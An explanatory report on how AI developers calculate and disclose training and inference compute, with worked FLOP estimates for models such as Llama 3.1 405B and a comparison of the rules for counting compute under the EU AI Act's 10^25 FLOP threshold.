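# Training and inference compute in AI developers' safety reports: what is disclosed and what can be compared

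## What compute is and where it enters a safety report

Companies that develop large AI models publish safety reports that describe what a model can do, what harm it might cause, and how the company tested it. Some of these reports also state how much compute was used to build or test the model. Compute is the amount of calculation a computer performs, and it is one of the main costs of building and running an AI model.

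Suppose a reader wants to use two developers' safety reports to find out whether they put similar resources into building and testing their models. One report gives the number of operations in the main training run, while the other gives a type of chip and the number of weeks it ran. On a test of hacking skill, one developer let its model try each task once and the other allowed ten attempts. The reader cannot tell whether these efforts were nearly equal or very unequal without knowing the units and what work each figure covers.

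### Operations, speeds and sizes

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication, on numbers in the format that AI chips use. Compute is a count of such operations. The speed of a chip is a different quantity, FLOP per second, and the abbreviations look so alike that people mix them up. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked case. NVIDIA's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip at full speed for a week performs

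312 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

Ten thousand of these chips would perform about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP in that week. A thousand of them would need ten weeks to do the same work, and the compute figure would be identical. (Real training runs reach only part of the peak speed, so the true totals are lower.)

The word "compute" has more than one meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that it can also mean the speed of a processor or the chips themselves. A company that says it "doubled its compute" may mean that it has twice as many chips or that it did twice as much calculation.

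Because the totals are so large, people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10^26 is one order of magnitude above 10^25. Comparing exponents alone can be misleading, because two totals with different exponents can be closer than two with the same exponent. For example, 1.1 × 10^25 is only about a fifth larger than 9 × 10^24, but 9 × 10^25 is about eight times as large as 1.1 × 10^25.

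Reports often give parameter and token counts alongside a compute figure, or in place of one. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, typically a short word or part of a longer one. Compute rises with both counts, because a model with more parameters performs more operations on each token, and it repeats those operations for every additional token.

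Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, follows the relation almost exactly. It comes in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and every token passes through all the parameters. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that both sizes were trained on about 6 trillion tokens in the first stage. The smaller model took 234,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) and the larger took 1.05 million. The larger model therefore used 4.5 times as many GPU-hours for 4.6 times as many parameters. A report that gives only the parameter count leaves out the number of training tokens, which is also needed to estimate compute.

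### Where the compute goes

Olmo 3 is also a good model to follow from beginning to end, because Morrison and colleagues measured its development stage by stage.

Before committing to a large training run, developers train smaller or partial models to choose settings and data mixtures, and some of these runs fail. For Olmo 3, these experiments took 6.85 million GPU-hours across all stages of development, or 82% of the total. The final runs that produced the released models took the other 1.49 million.

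Other evidence points the same way. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of the research compute budget at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. For the speech model Moshi, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) puts final training below 4% of all compute, with 71% going to design and tuning. These figures are not directly comparable. Denain and Wu count dollars, and their totals include synthetic data, which Morrison and colleagues count separately from their 82%. Chips also tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so the final run's share of operations is probably higher than its share of spending. Still, a figure for the final run alone covers a minority of the total in each case.

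Counting experiments as well as the final training run can change which of two models used more compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI models, thinks the final run for OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than that for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But it thinks GPT-5's whole development likely used more, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch inferred this from company-wide spending, and no one has checked the inference against a measurement of either model.

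The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a large body of data and acquires its general abilities. It is the largest of the final runs, at 1.28 million GPU-hours for the two Olmo sizes combined. Mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data, follows.

Developers also use models to write training examples, known as synthetic data. The Olmo team did this on a separate supercomputer and used 4.87 million GPU-hours, but its chips were slower, so these hours are not directly comparable with the others. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a much smaller project that trained language models entirely on synthetic data, using 10,804 GPU-hours to generate text and 4,936 to train on it. These figures exclude calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that supplied the first examples, so they understate the compute used to produce the data.

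Post-training then turns the general model into a usable one. It includes fine-tuning, which is more training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, the ordinary use of a trained model to produce output, and it can take far more compute than adjusting the parameters. For the "Think" version of the larger Olmo model, which reasons at length before answering, the attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and generating them took 87% of the energy used in that version's own post-training. The chips that adjusted the parameters spent about three quarters of their time waiting for attempts, so GPU-hours should not be read as a count of operations.

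Safety tests are also mostly inference, because the developer gives the model tasks and studies its output. Heim and Koessler add that a thorough test should include some fine-tuning, to bring out abilities that the model does not show at first. Few public figures exist for how much compute testing uses. *It's All Training* lists 71 GPU-hours for evaluation out of roughly 16,000, under half a percent, but it describes a small research project that measured ordinary performance, so it is a poor guide to how much a large company would use to look for dangerous abilities. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that such a company has a reason to limit the compute it uses for safety, since it could otherwise use that compute to serve customers or build stronger models.

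Once the model works, the company's own staff use it, for example to write code and run research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists this internal inference separately from service to customers, because a shift towards internal use could indicate that AI systems are taking over more of AI research.

The compute needed to serve customers grows with use. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* made a rough calculation when OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models of that period were trained on the order of 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token in training takes about three times as much compute as generating one in use. Training therefore took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens, close to the 36 trillion generated in a year of service. The volumes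 are long out of date, but the calculation shows how serving a model can take as much compute as training it.

The table sets these activities side by side, with Morrison and colleagues' GPU-hours for the whole Olmo 3 family.

| Where compute goes | Training or inference | Olmo 3, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Both | 6.85 million |
| Pretraining | Training | 1.28 million |
| Synthetic data | Inference, whose output becomes training data | 4.87 million, on different chips |
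| Post-training (with mid-training) | Both: the model generates attempts, then training adjusts it | 0.20 million |
| Safety tests | Mostly inference | No separate figure |
| Internal use | Inference | No figure |
| Service to customers | Inference | No figure |

Generating attempts during reinforcement learning is a form of inference, but its purpose is to train the model. "Training compute" and "inference compute" therefore overlap unless a developer says where it draws the line.

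### The documents and who writes them

A model's developer writes its safety reports, which go by different names. A *model card* summarizes a model's purpose, training data, test performance and safety features. A *system card* covers, in principle, a whole product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, web access and other components. In practice, the title is a poor guide to the contents. In November 2025, Anthropic issued a system card for its new flagship model, Claude Opus 4.5, and Google DeepMind issued a model card for its own new flagship, Gemini 3 Pro. Chan and colleagues mention that Anthropic's card even includes a staff survey on whether the model could replace a junior researcher.

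In a *technical report*, engineers describe how they built the model, including its design, data, hardware and training. A compute figure fits most naturally there. In a *risk report*, the developer argues from test results and safeguards how much risk its models pose and whether that risk is acceptable. This is close to what safety engineers call a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

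Companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out in advance how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. A safety report instead gives the findings on a particular model or group of models. Neither is an audit, and although outside bodies run their own tests, hardly anyone except the developer and any company that rents it chips can see how much compute a training run used.

### Why compute appears in them

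Compute is a rough indicator of what a model can do. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which more training compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each link is a correlation with exceptions, and they call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". It is useful because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

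Laws make use of that property. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and places extra duties on its provider, once training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a limit known as a compute threshold. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports the training compute of the language model it is named after for this reason. It adds up all the training phases, arrives at 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP and concludes that the extra duties do not apply. That is about 1/175 of the threshold, so disputes over what to count would not change the conclusion. For a model just under the threshold, how synthetic data or reinforcement learning is counted could decide whether the duties apply. Inference after release is not counted. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing regime of this kind bases its duties on training compute and none on inference.

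Inference compute also matters because every test result depends on it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer during use. A score therefore reflects both the model and its test budget, which is the most inference compute the model may use on one task. If one developer allows a single attempt at each hacking task and another allows ten, the second developer's model may score higher without being more capable. Readers could not detect this from even an exact training compute figure, because the difference arises after training.

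## How a training compute figure is calculated

A developer can calculate training compute from the chips it used or from the model it trained. The methods use different inputs, so anyone with both sets can check one result against the other. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out both methods for companies that need to know whether a model has passed an EU compute threshold.

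### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is the utilisation, the share of that peak speed the run achieved. Developers often publish the product of N and L in chip-hours, which can be multiplied by 3,600 to get chip-seconds. If the number of chips changed during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. If the run mixed several types of chip, H is an average weighted by the number of each type.

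A company can look up the first three quantities in its own records and the chip maker's specifications, but utilisation takes more work to determine. Chips run below their peak speed because they sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips. Engineers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens each chip processes per second by the number of operations each token needs, then dividing by the chip's peak speed. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates a utilisation of 49.46% for LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model that processed about 380 tokens per second on each A100 chip.

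### Counting from the model

The architecture method needs no information about hardware. It applies to dense transformers. The transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models, and in a dense one every token passes through all the parameters. The formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic done with each parameter. Nearly all of a model's parameters are in matrices, large grids of numbers. To process a token, the model multiplies the numbers that represent it by the parameters in a matrix and adds up the products. Each parameter therefore accounts for one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP per token. This is the forward pass, the only pass a finished model runs to produce output. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast chips can run language models, counts the operations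 in Meta's Llama 3 one matrix at a time, with the same factor of 2 for each. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), a Llama model with 70 billion parameters used 2.18 × 10^20 FLOP to process 1.56 billion tokens, which is also almost exactly 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

Training adds a backward pass. The training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and works out how each parameter should change to make the error smaller. This takes two more multiplications at every matrix. One finds how the error depends on the numbers that entered the matrix, so that the program can pass the correction back to earlier layers. The other finds how the error depends on the parameters themselves. Each is as large as the multiplication in the forward pass, so each adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token:

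2 (forward) + 2 (error with respect to inputs) + 2 (error with respect to parameters) = 6

This is also why a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in use. Updating the parameters afterwards adds very little, because the program updates them only once per batch, and a batch can hold millions of tokens.

The formula leaves out the comparisons a transformer makes in attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier tokens in its context (the stretch of text it is working on). These comparisons multiply tokens by tokens, not by parameters, so P does not account for them, and their number grows with the length of the context. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, which has 126 layers, each 16,384 numbers wide, attention adds about 4% to the formula's result at a context of 8,000 tokens and about two thirds at 128,000. The Commission treats the omission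 as negligible if the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds that threshold by a factor of millions even at 128,000 tokens, so the test does not detect the large omission there. In practice, developers have done most pretraining on short contexts, where the error is small.

### Both methods on Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is no longer near the frontier, but Meta published the inputs for both methods. Its paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion training tokens and a total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The architecture method yields

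6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP.

This matches the published total, so Meta probably used the same formula.

For the hardware method, the model card that covers the whole Llama 3.1 family, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, lists 30.84 million hours on H100 chips for the 405B model. The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second. At full speed, the chips would have performed

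30.84 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP.

Dividing Meta's total by this number gives the utilisation that the two methods jointly imply:

(3.8 × 10^25) ÷ (1.10 × 10^26) ≈ 35%.

Meta's paper reports higher values: 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% in a later training stage with 128,000-token contexts.

Most of the gap probably comes from lost time. Meta measured utilisation while the chips were training, but over one 54-day period it counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected and most of those due to faulty hardware. A single failed chip could force the whole job to restart. Meta puts effective training time at a little over 90% of elapsed time, so if the 30.84 million hours include the stoppages, 41% utilisation during training becomes about 37% overall. Attention could account for the rest, because engineers often include it when they measure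 utilisation, while 6 × P × D leaves it out. (For LLaMA 65B, 6 operations per parameter would give a utilisation of 47.5%, and adding attention brings it to the 49.46% above.) The chip-hours may also cover the long-context stage, which came after the 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta does not break the hours down, so the exact split is unknown.

If Meta had published only the chip-hours and the 41%, a reader would have calculated 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 18% above Meta's own total. The card also lists 39.3 million GPU-hours for the family's three models combined, just before the hours for each model. A reader could easily mistake that total for the 405B model's hours, which would raise the estimate by another 27%.

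The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks because both rely on the architecture method's count of operations per token. Engineers use that count to measure utilisation, so multiplying chip-hours by measured utilisation gives a result close to 6 × P × D. Comparing the two results can reveal missing hours, the wrong chip or the wrong parameter count, but not an error that went into both calculations, and here every input came from Meta.

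### Where the calculation goes wrong

The largest errors come from models that are not dense. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the parameters belong to parallel blocks called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. P should therefore count only the parameters used to process each token, called the active parameters. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, which is correct for the dense models its formula covers but much too high for a mixture of experts.

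Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from 2026, describes a model with 512 experts in each expert layer, of which each token uses 8. In round numbers it has 35 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion, so using the total would inflate the result about 29 times. The exact counts are 34.7 billion and 962 billion, and the model processed 33.55 trillion tokens in pretraining and mid-training:

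- with active parameters, 6 × (34.7 × 10^9) × (33.55 × 10^12) ≈ 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP;
- with total parameters, 6 × (962 × 10^9) × (33.55 × 10^12) ≈ 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

The correct figure is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, at least before reinforcement learning is added. The wrong one is above 10^26.

The hardware figures show that the calculation should use active parameters, not total parameters. Pretraining on 30 trillion tokens used 8,192 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips. Microsoft AI says that overhead took 51 hours and that the run achieved 90% of its ideal pace, which implies that it lasted about 510 hours. At the peak speed Microsoft AI uses for these chips, 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, they could have performed about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. Active parameters give an implied utilisation of 17%, a little under the 20% or so that Microsoft AI reports, while total parameters give an impossible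 460%.

The token count, D, includes every token each time the model processes it, so it can be much larger than the dataset. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model on a dataset of 61 billion tokens and went through it 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. Using the dataset's size for D would make the result 164 times too low. Developers usually repeat data less. Microsoft AI, for example, got 16.4 trillion training tokens from 7.4 trillion distinct tokens of code.

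In the hardware method, the peak speed depends on number precision, because chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The peak speed in the formula has to be the one the developer used to measure utilisation. Microsoft AI trained with a mixture of 8-, 16- and 32-bit numbers but measured its 20% utilisation against the 16-bit peak, so a reader who used the 8-bit peak would get about double the right answer. Chip makers also advertise a higher peak for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the numbers, and using that peak by mistake has the same effect.

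Compute figures can also differ in whether they count work that the chips do twice. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard some and recompute them when needed. If a run repeats the whole forward pass, it performs 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, a third more. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts* quotes a formula for training time from Megatron-LM, a widely used training program, that has an 8 where the standard formula has a 6, and a repeated forward pass would explain the difference. The Commission says that developers need not count recomputed activations. Microsoft AI recomputed some activations throughout training but left them out of its utilisation figure, and Meta avoided recomputation at its normal context length by fitting everything in memory,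 so the two companies' figures are consistent in this respect. A developer that read the number of operations from the chips' own counters would include the repeated work and report a higher total for an identical run.

Multiplying the size of a data centre by the length of a project overstates training compute if some of the hardware was idle. Meta's cluster had about 24,000 chips, but Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on at most 16,000 of them, so counting the whole cluster would add 50%. For an earlier version of its model, Microsoft AI ran 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the others as spares.

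Chip-hours are of little use for estimating training compute without a chip type or a utilisation figure. The table converts one million chip-hours into FLOP for three NVIDIA chips, using 16-bit peak speeds of 312 trillion operations per second for the A100, 989 trillion for the H100 and 2,500 trillion for the GB200.

| Chip | At 20% utilisation | At 35% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2.2 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 5.6 × 10^23 |
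| H100 | 7.1 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| GB200 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^24 |

The largest value is 20 times the smallest. An H100 at 50% utilization does the same amount of work per hour as a GB200 at 20%, so a newer chip does not necessarily produce a larger total.

### The European Commission's guidance

There was no standard way to measure training compute when Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024. They did not think the details mattered much, since the compute used for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error of 30% equals about ten weeks of growth. Such an error matters little when studying trends over several years, but it matters more for a legal threshold, where a small difference can decide which duties a company has.

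An annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act covers how to calculate training compute. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation they set out. Providers, the companies that put a model on the market, may use the hardware method, the architecture method or any other method. They should document their assumptions, method and uncertainty, and count all operations equally whatever the precision, so that an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one. This keeps the count simple, but a company that switches to lower-precision numbers can then perform more operations, and so report more compute, with the same chips in the same time.

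The estimate should also be accurate, "in the providers' best judgement", to within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission allows this margin partly because a company may have to estimate compute before training finishes.

Suppose a provider reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold of 10^25. The margin is 30% of the reported figure, so the true value could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. The provider could have followed the guidance on accuracy and still have a model above the threshold. The same doubt applies to any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, since the margin around each includes the threshold. Microsoft AI's figure of 7.0 × 10^24 for pretraining and mid-training is just below this range, and adding 30% brings it to 9.1 × 10^24, which is still under the threshold.

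An assumption about utilisation can determine whether a compute estimate exceeds a regulatory threshold. In one of the Commission's examples, an image generator's model card gives 200,000 hours on A100 chips but no utilisation. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and a peak of 300 trillion operations per second, and gets about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which it rounds to 10^23. Above 10^23 FLOP, it will normally treat a model of this kind as "general-purpose", which makes the model subject to the AI Act's basic duties for that category. At 40% utilisation, the estimate would be 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold.

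A utilisation of 50% is not a safe default for large runs either. Applying it to Llama 3.1 405B's chip-hours gives 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's total is 31% lower, so the estimate falls just outside the Commission's margin. For Microsoft AI's model, 50% is more than double the reported utilisation.

### Estimating from outside

Outsiders use the same two formulas and guess any inputs the developer hasn't disclosed. Open models are the easiest to estimate, because anyone can download and count the parameters, and the developer often publishes the number of training tokens. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data for many languages, estimates the compute of more than a dozen open models as 6 × P × D. For Trinity Large, a mixture of experts with 400 billion parameters, it correctly uses the 13 billion active ones and 17 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion would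 have given 4.1 × 10^25, well over the EU threshold. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model, it gets 3.7 × 10^23. The Commission reports the same value for an unnamed model with the same number of parameters and tokens. Anyone with the inputs can reproduce such an estimate, but it relies on the developer's reported token count and covers only the training stages that used those tokens.

Training compute is much harder to estimate for closed models. If a company keeps both the parameter count and the token count secret, an outsider has to rely on reports of how many chips the company had, what type it used and how long the run lasted. An outsider can also divide a budget by the price of a chip-hour to get a rough number of chip-hours. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 uses evidence of this kind. Outsiders cannot tell from company-wide spending how much went to any one model, so it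 is better evidence of which of two efforts was larger than of a specific number in FLOP.

An invented example shows how uncertainty in the inputs compounds. Suppose reliable reports indicate that a company trained a model on 20,000 to 40,000 H100s for 60 to 120 days, at 30% to 45% utilisation. The lowest values together give 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the highest give 1.8 × 10^26, six times as much. All three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so a 90% interval would be narrower. If the inputs are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the top of that interval is a little under three times the bottom. That is still far wider than the Commission's margin, and it assumes that the reports are right about the chip type and that the company used all the chips for one model.

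An outsider with no information about hardware can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known and assume that similar scores took similar amounts of compute. This only works if the developers' methods were about equally efficient. If a company found a way to get the same performance from half the compute, the estimate for its model would be twice the true figure. Such an estimate also can't be used to study how compute affects capability, because it is based on an assumption about that relationship.

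## What counts as training compute

The formulas for training compute give a total for whatever work someone puts into them. They do not settle which work belongs there, and developers, regulators and researchers draw that boundary in different places. An invented model shows how far apart the answers can be. Its developer used:

- 6 × 10^24 FLOP on the final pretraining run;
- 2 × 10^24 on post-training, including the attempts the model generated during reinforcement learning;
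- 3 × 10^24 on generating synthetic data, which the developer kept private and of which it used only a tenth;
- 4 × 10^25 on training a larger model, the parent, which wrote that data (training one model on another's outputs is called distillation);
- 2 × 10^25 on experiments and failed runs.

The table adds these up under five rules, in units of 10^24 FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is 10 in these units.

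| Work | Pretraining run only | Parameter updates | Updates and kept synthetic data | EU cumulative | All upstream work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Post-training | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Synthetic data | – | – | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Parent model | – | – | – | – | 40 |
| Experiments | – | – | – | – | 20 |
| **Total** | **6** | **8** | **8.3** | **11** | **71** |

The model is the same in every column, but it crosses the threshold only in the last two. The largest total is almost 12 times the smallest.

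### From the pretraining run to every parameter update

The narrowest rule counts only the final pretraining run. Readers often apply it without meaning to, because they can calculate the total from just a parameter count and a pretraining token count. Meta's total for Llama 3.1 405B is an example. Such a total is easy to check, but it leaves out post-training, which is no longer negligible for some models.

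Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) recommended a wider rule in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Their rule counts all computation that contributes directly to updates of the model's parameters. In unclear cases, computation counts if it updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

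Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute. They count all of the search because it depended on how well the program played at that moment, and the resulting positions would have been much less useful for training another model. For the same reason, the compute a language model uses to generate attempts during reinforcement learning also counts. Under this rule, the invented model's total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

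Synthetic data usually fails both tests, because a developer can generate it in advance and reuse it for other models. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate it, just as everyone leaves out the effort behind human-written text. They also argue that an auditor would struggle to tell which documents in a dataset came from a model, let alone which model, and that the count should be the same whether a developer generates its data in-house or buys the same data.

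If the compute used to generate synthetic data does count, someone also has to decide whether to include the compute spent on discarded outputs. A developer might generate 100 answers and train only on the best one, so the compute behind each usable example depends on how strict the filter is. The invented developer kept a tenth of its synthetic data. Counting only that tenth adds 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

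Erben and colleagues would also let providers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of training compute, unless the authority asks for it. This would spare developers a lot of work on trivial items. For Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, Erben and colleagues estimate that one post-training step, which trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1/80,000 of the model's total. Near a threshold, however, a 20% allowance is large, since it could reduce a count of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to 9.6 × 10^24.

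The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, had already published a boundary much like this one in a May 2024 brief on measuring training compute. According to Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, the brief recommended counting only end-to-end training and leaving out recomputed work and discarded branches of development. They thought this would let developers hide much of their work, though they knew of no other openly available guidance at the time. Erben and colleagues viewed the brief more favorably and based their own proposed guidance on it.

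### The EU's cumulative training compute

The AI Act's 10^25 threshold applies to *cumulative* training compute. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble describes this as the computation used across activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues acknowledged that this wording counted against their advice on synthetic data, and the European Commission followed the recital.

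In the annex to its 2025 guidelines, the Commission says providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It gives examples of what counts and what does not, but it decided that a complete list of activities was not feasible because methods vary too much and change too quickly.

Training compute includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples the developer discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it should count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. The hypothetical model's full 3 × 10^24 therefore counts, which brings its total to 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold.

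The Commission also counts the compute used to produce existing parameters that a developer builds into a new model. For example, a developer can average the parameters of several trained models (merging) or start training from an existing model's parameters instead of random numbers. Erben and colleagues would count less in some of these cases. Suppose a developer assembles a mixture of experts from ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's wording, the total would apparently be 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, arguing that combining models does not necessarily create new capabilities. They concede that a developer could exploit their rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

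Providers do not have to count six kinds of compute. The Commission gives reasons for only some of these exclusions.

The stated reason for excluding the compute used to generate public synthetic data is that such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. But a developer can lower its total by making its own data public. If the hypothetical developer published its synthetic dataset before training, its total would drop from 1.1 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^24 with no change to the model. Rivals could then use the data too, which makes publishing it less attractive. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators could keep counting resources that the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before development began. The Commission's annex has no such provision.

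**Evaluations and red-teaming.** Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find harmful behaviour. The Commission excludes evaluations and red-teaming from training compute when they are purely diagnostic and do not improve the model. Few test results stay purely diagnostic, because developers use them to choose between versions and decide what to train next. Casper and colleagues regard this cycle of training, testing and retraining as an integral part of development. Because the exclusion covers only "purely" diagnostic work, developers have to judge where diagnosis ends.

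The Commission excludes compute used for exploratory research and failed experiments because it improves the model only through the lessons people learn from it. Erben and colleagues compare these lessons to the insights from earlier research that go into every new model. The objection is that this exclusion leaves out a large amount of compute. Experiments took 82% of the GPU-hours in the development of Olmo 3, and the invented developer used almost twice as much compute on them as on everything the EU counts.

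It is also unclear from the annex whether training compute includes rejected models. If a developer trains ten complete candidates and releases the best, the other nine could count for the same reason as the 90 rejected samples, which the developer needed to find the best ones. They could also be treated as failed experiments, which do not count.

The Commission excludes the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, but counts the compute the parent uses to generate private training data. It gives no reason for the exclusion, but Erben and colleagues supply a possible one. No one can reliably say how much of a parent's training compute contributes to better data for the new model, and developers often use other companies' models, whose compute is secret.

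But a developer could train one very large model, keep it in-house and distil it into a series of products that each stay under the threshold. The hypothetical parent model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the product's cumulative total. This objection would be weaker if the parent were itself subject to the AI Act, which it might be. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. It is debatable whether writing training data is such a process.

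**Training auxiliary models.** A reward model scores another model's outputs during reinforcement learning, and a value function predicts how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. The Commission excludes the compute used to train either one and gives no reason. Erben and colleagues would exclude an auxiliary model's training compute only if the model's parameters stay fixed while it helps to train the main model. If two models train together and each affects the other's training, they would count both. A value function that learns during the same run fits that description, and it can be as large as the model it helps to train.

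Casper and colleagues argue for counting all the work the hardware did, including recomputed activations. Their argument is weaker for recomputed activations than for other work, because repeating a calculation does not improve the model.

All of this applies only when a provider is assessing whether a model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, or when the model is already classified as posing systemic risk. For every other general-purpose model, the Commission defines training compute more narrowly, as the compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. A small model that used 8 × 10^22 FLOP for parameter updates and 5 × 10^22 FLOP to generate private synthetic data therefore has a training compute of 8 × 10^22 FLOP, not 1.3 × 10^23.

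A provider near 10^25 FLOP cannot choose the narrower definition by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk, because the wider count is part of how it determines whether the model poses such a risk. The Commission promised to review the guidelines as technology and practice change, but it appears not to have published a revised version as of October 2026.

### Counting all upstream work

Casper and colleagues are more concerned with how easily a developer could manipulate a compute total than with how well it predicts capability. Once legal duties depend on the total, developers have a reason to move work into categories the law exempts. Their first principle is therefore to count all the compute a developer uses to develop a model, even if the work was not strictly necessary, was far removed from the final run, or produced nothing that went into the released model. Under this principle,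 the invented model's total is 7.1 × 10^25.

They allow two exemptions. One covers open resources that a developer gets free from others, such as a downloaded dataset. Tracing the compute behind these resources is often impossible, and since anyone can use them, these resources set a minimum level of capability available to everybody. The other covers work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering illegal images out of the training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, or testing it for threats to national security. If this work counted, developers near a threshold would have a reason to do less of it.

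Both exemptions differ from the Commission's treatment. Suppose a developer starts from an open model that another company trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and adds 4 × 10^24 of its own. Under the Commission's annex, the cumulative total is 1.3 × 10^25, while Casper and colleagues count only the 4 × 10^24. They note that regulators may want a special rule for open models already over a threshold. Training a model to refuse criminal requests counts in the EU because it updates parameters, but Casper and colleagues would exempt it. They do count ordinary performance tests, which the EU leaves out.

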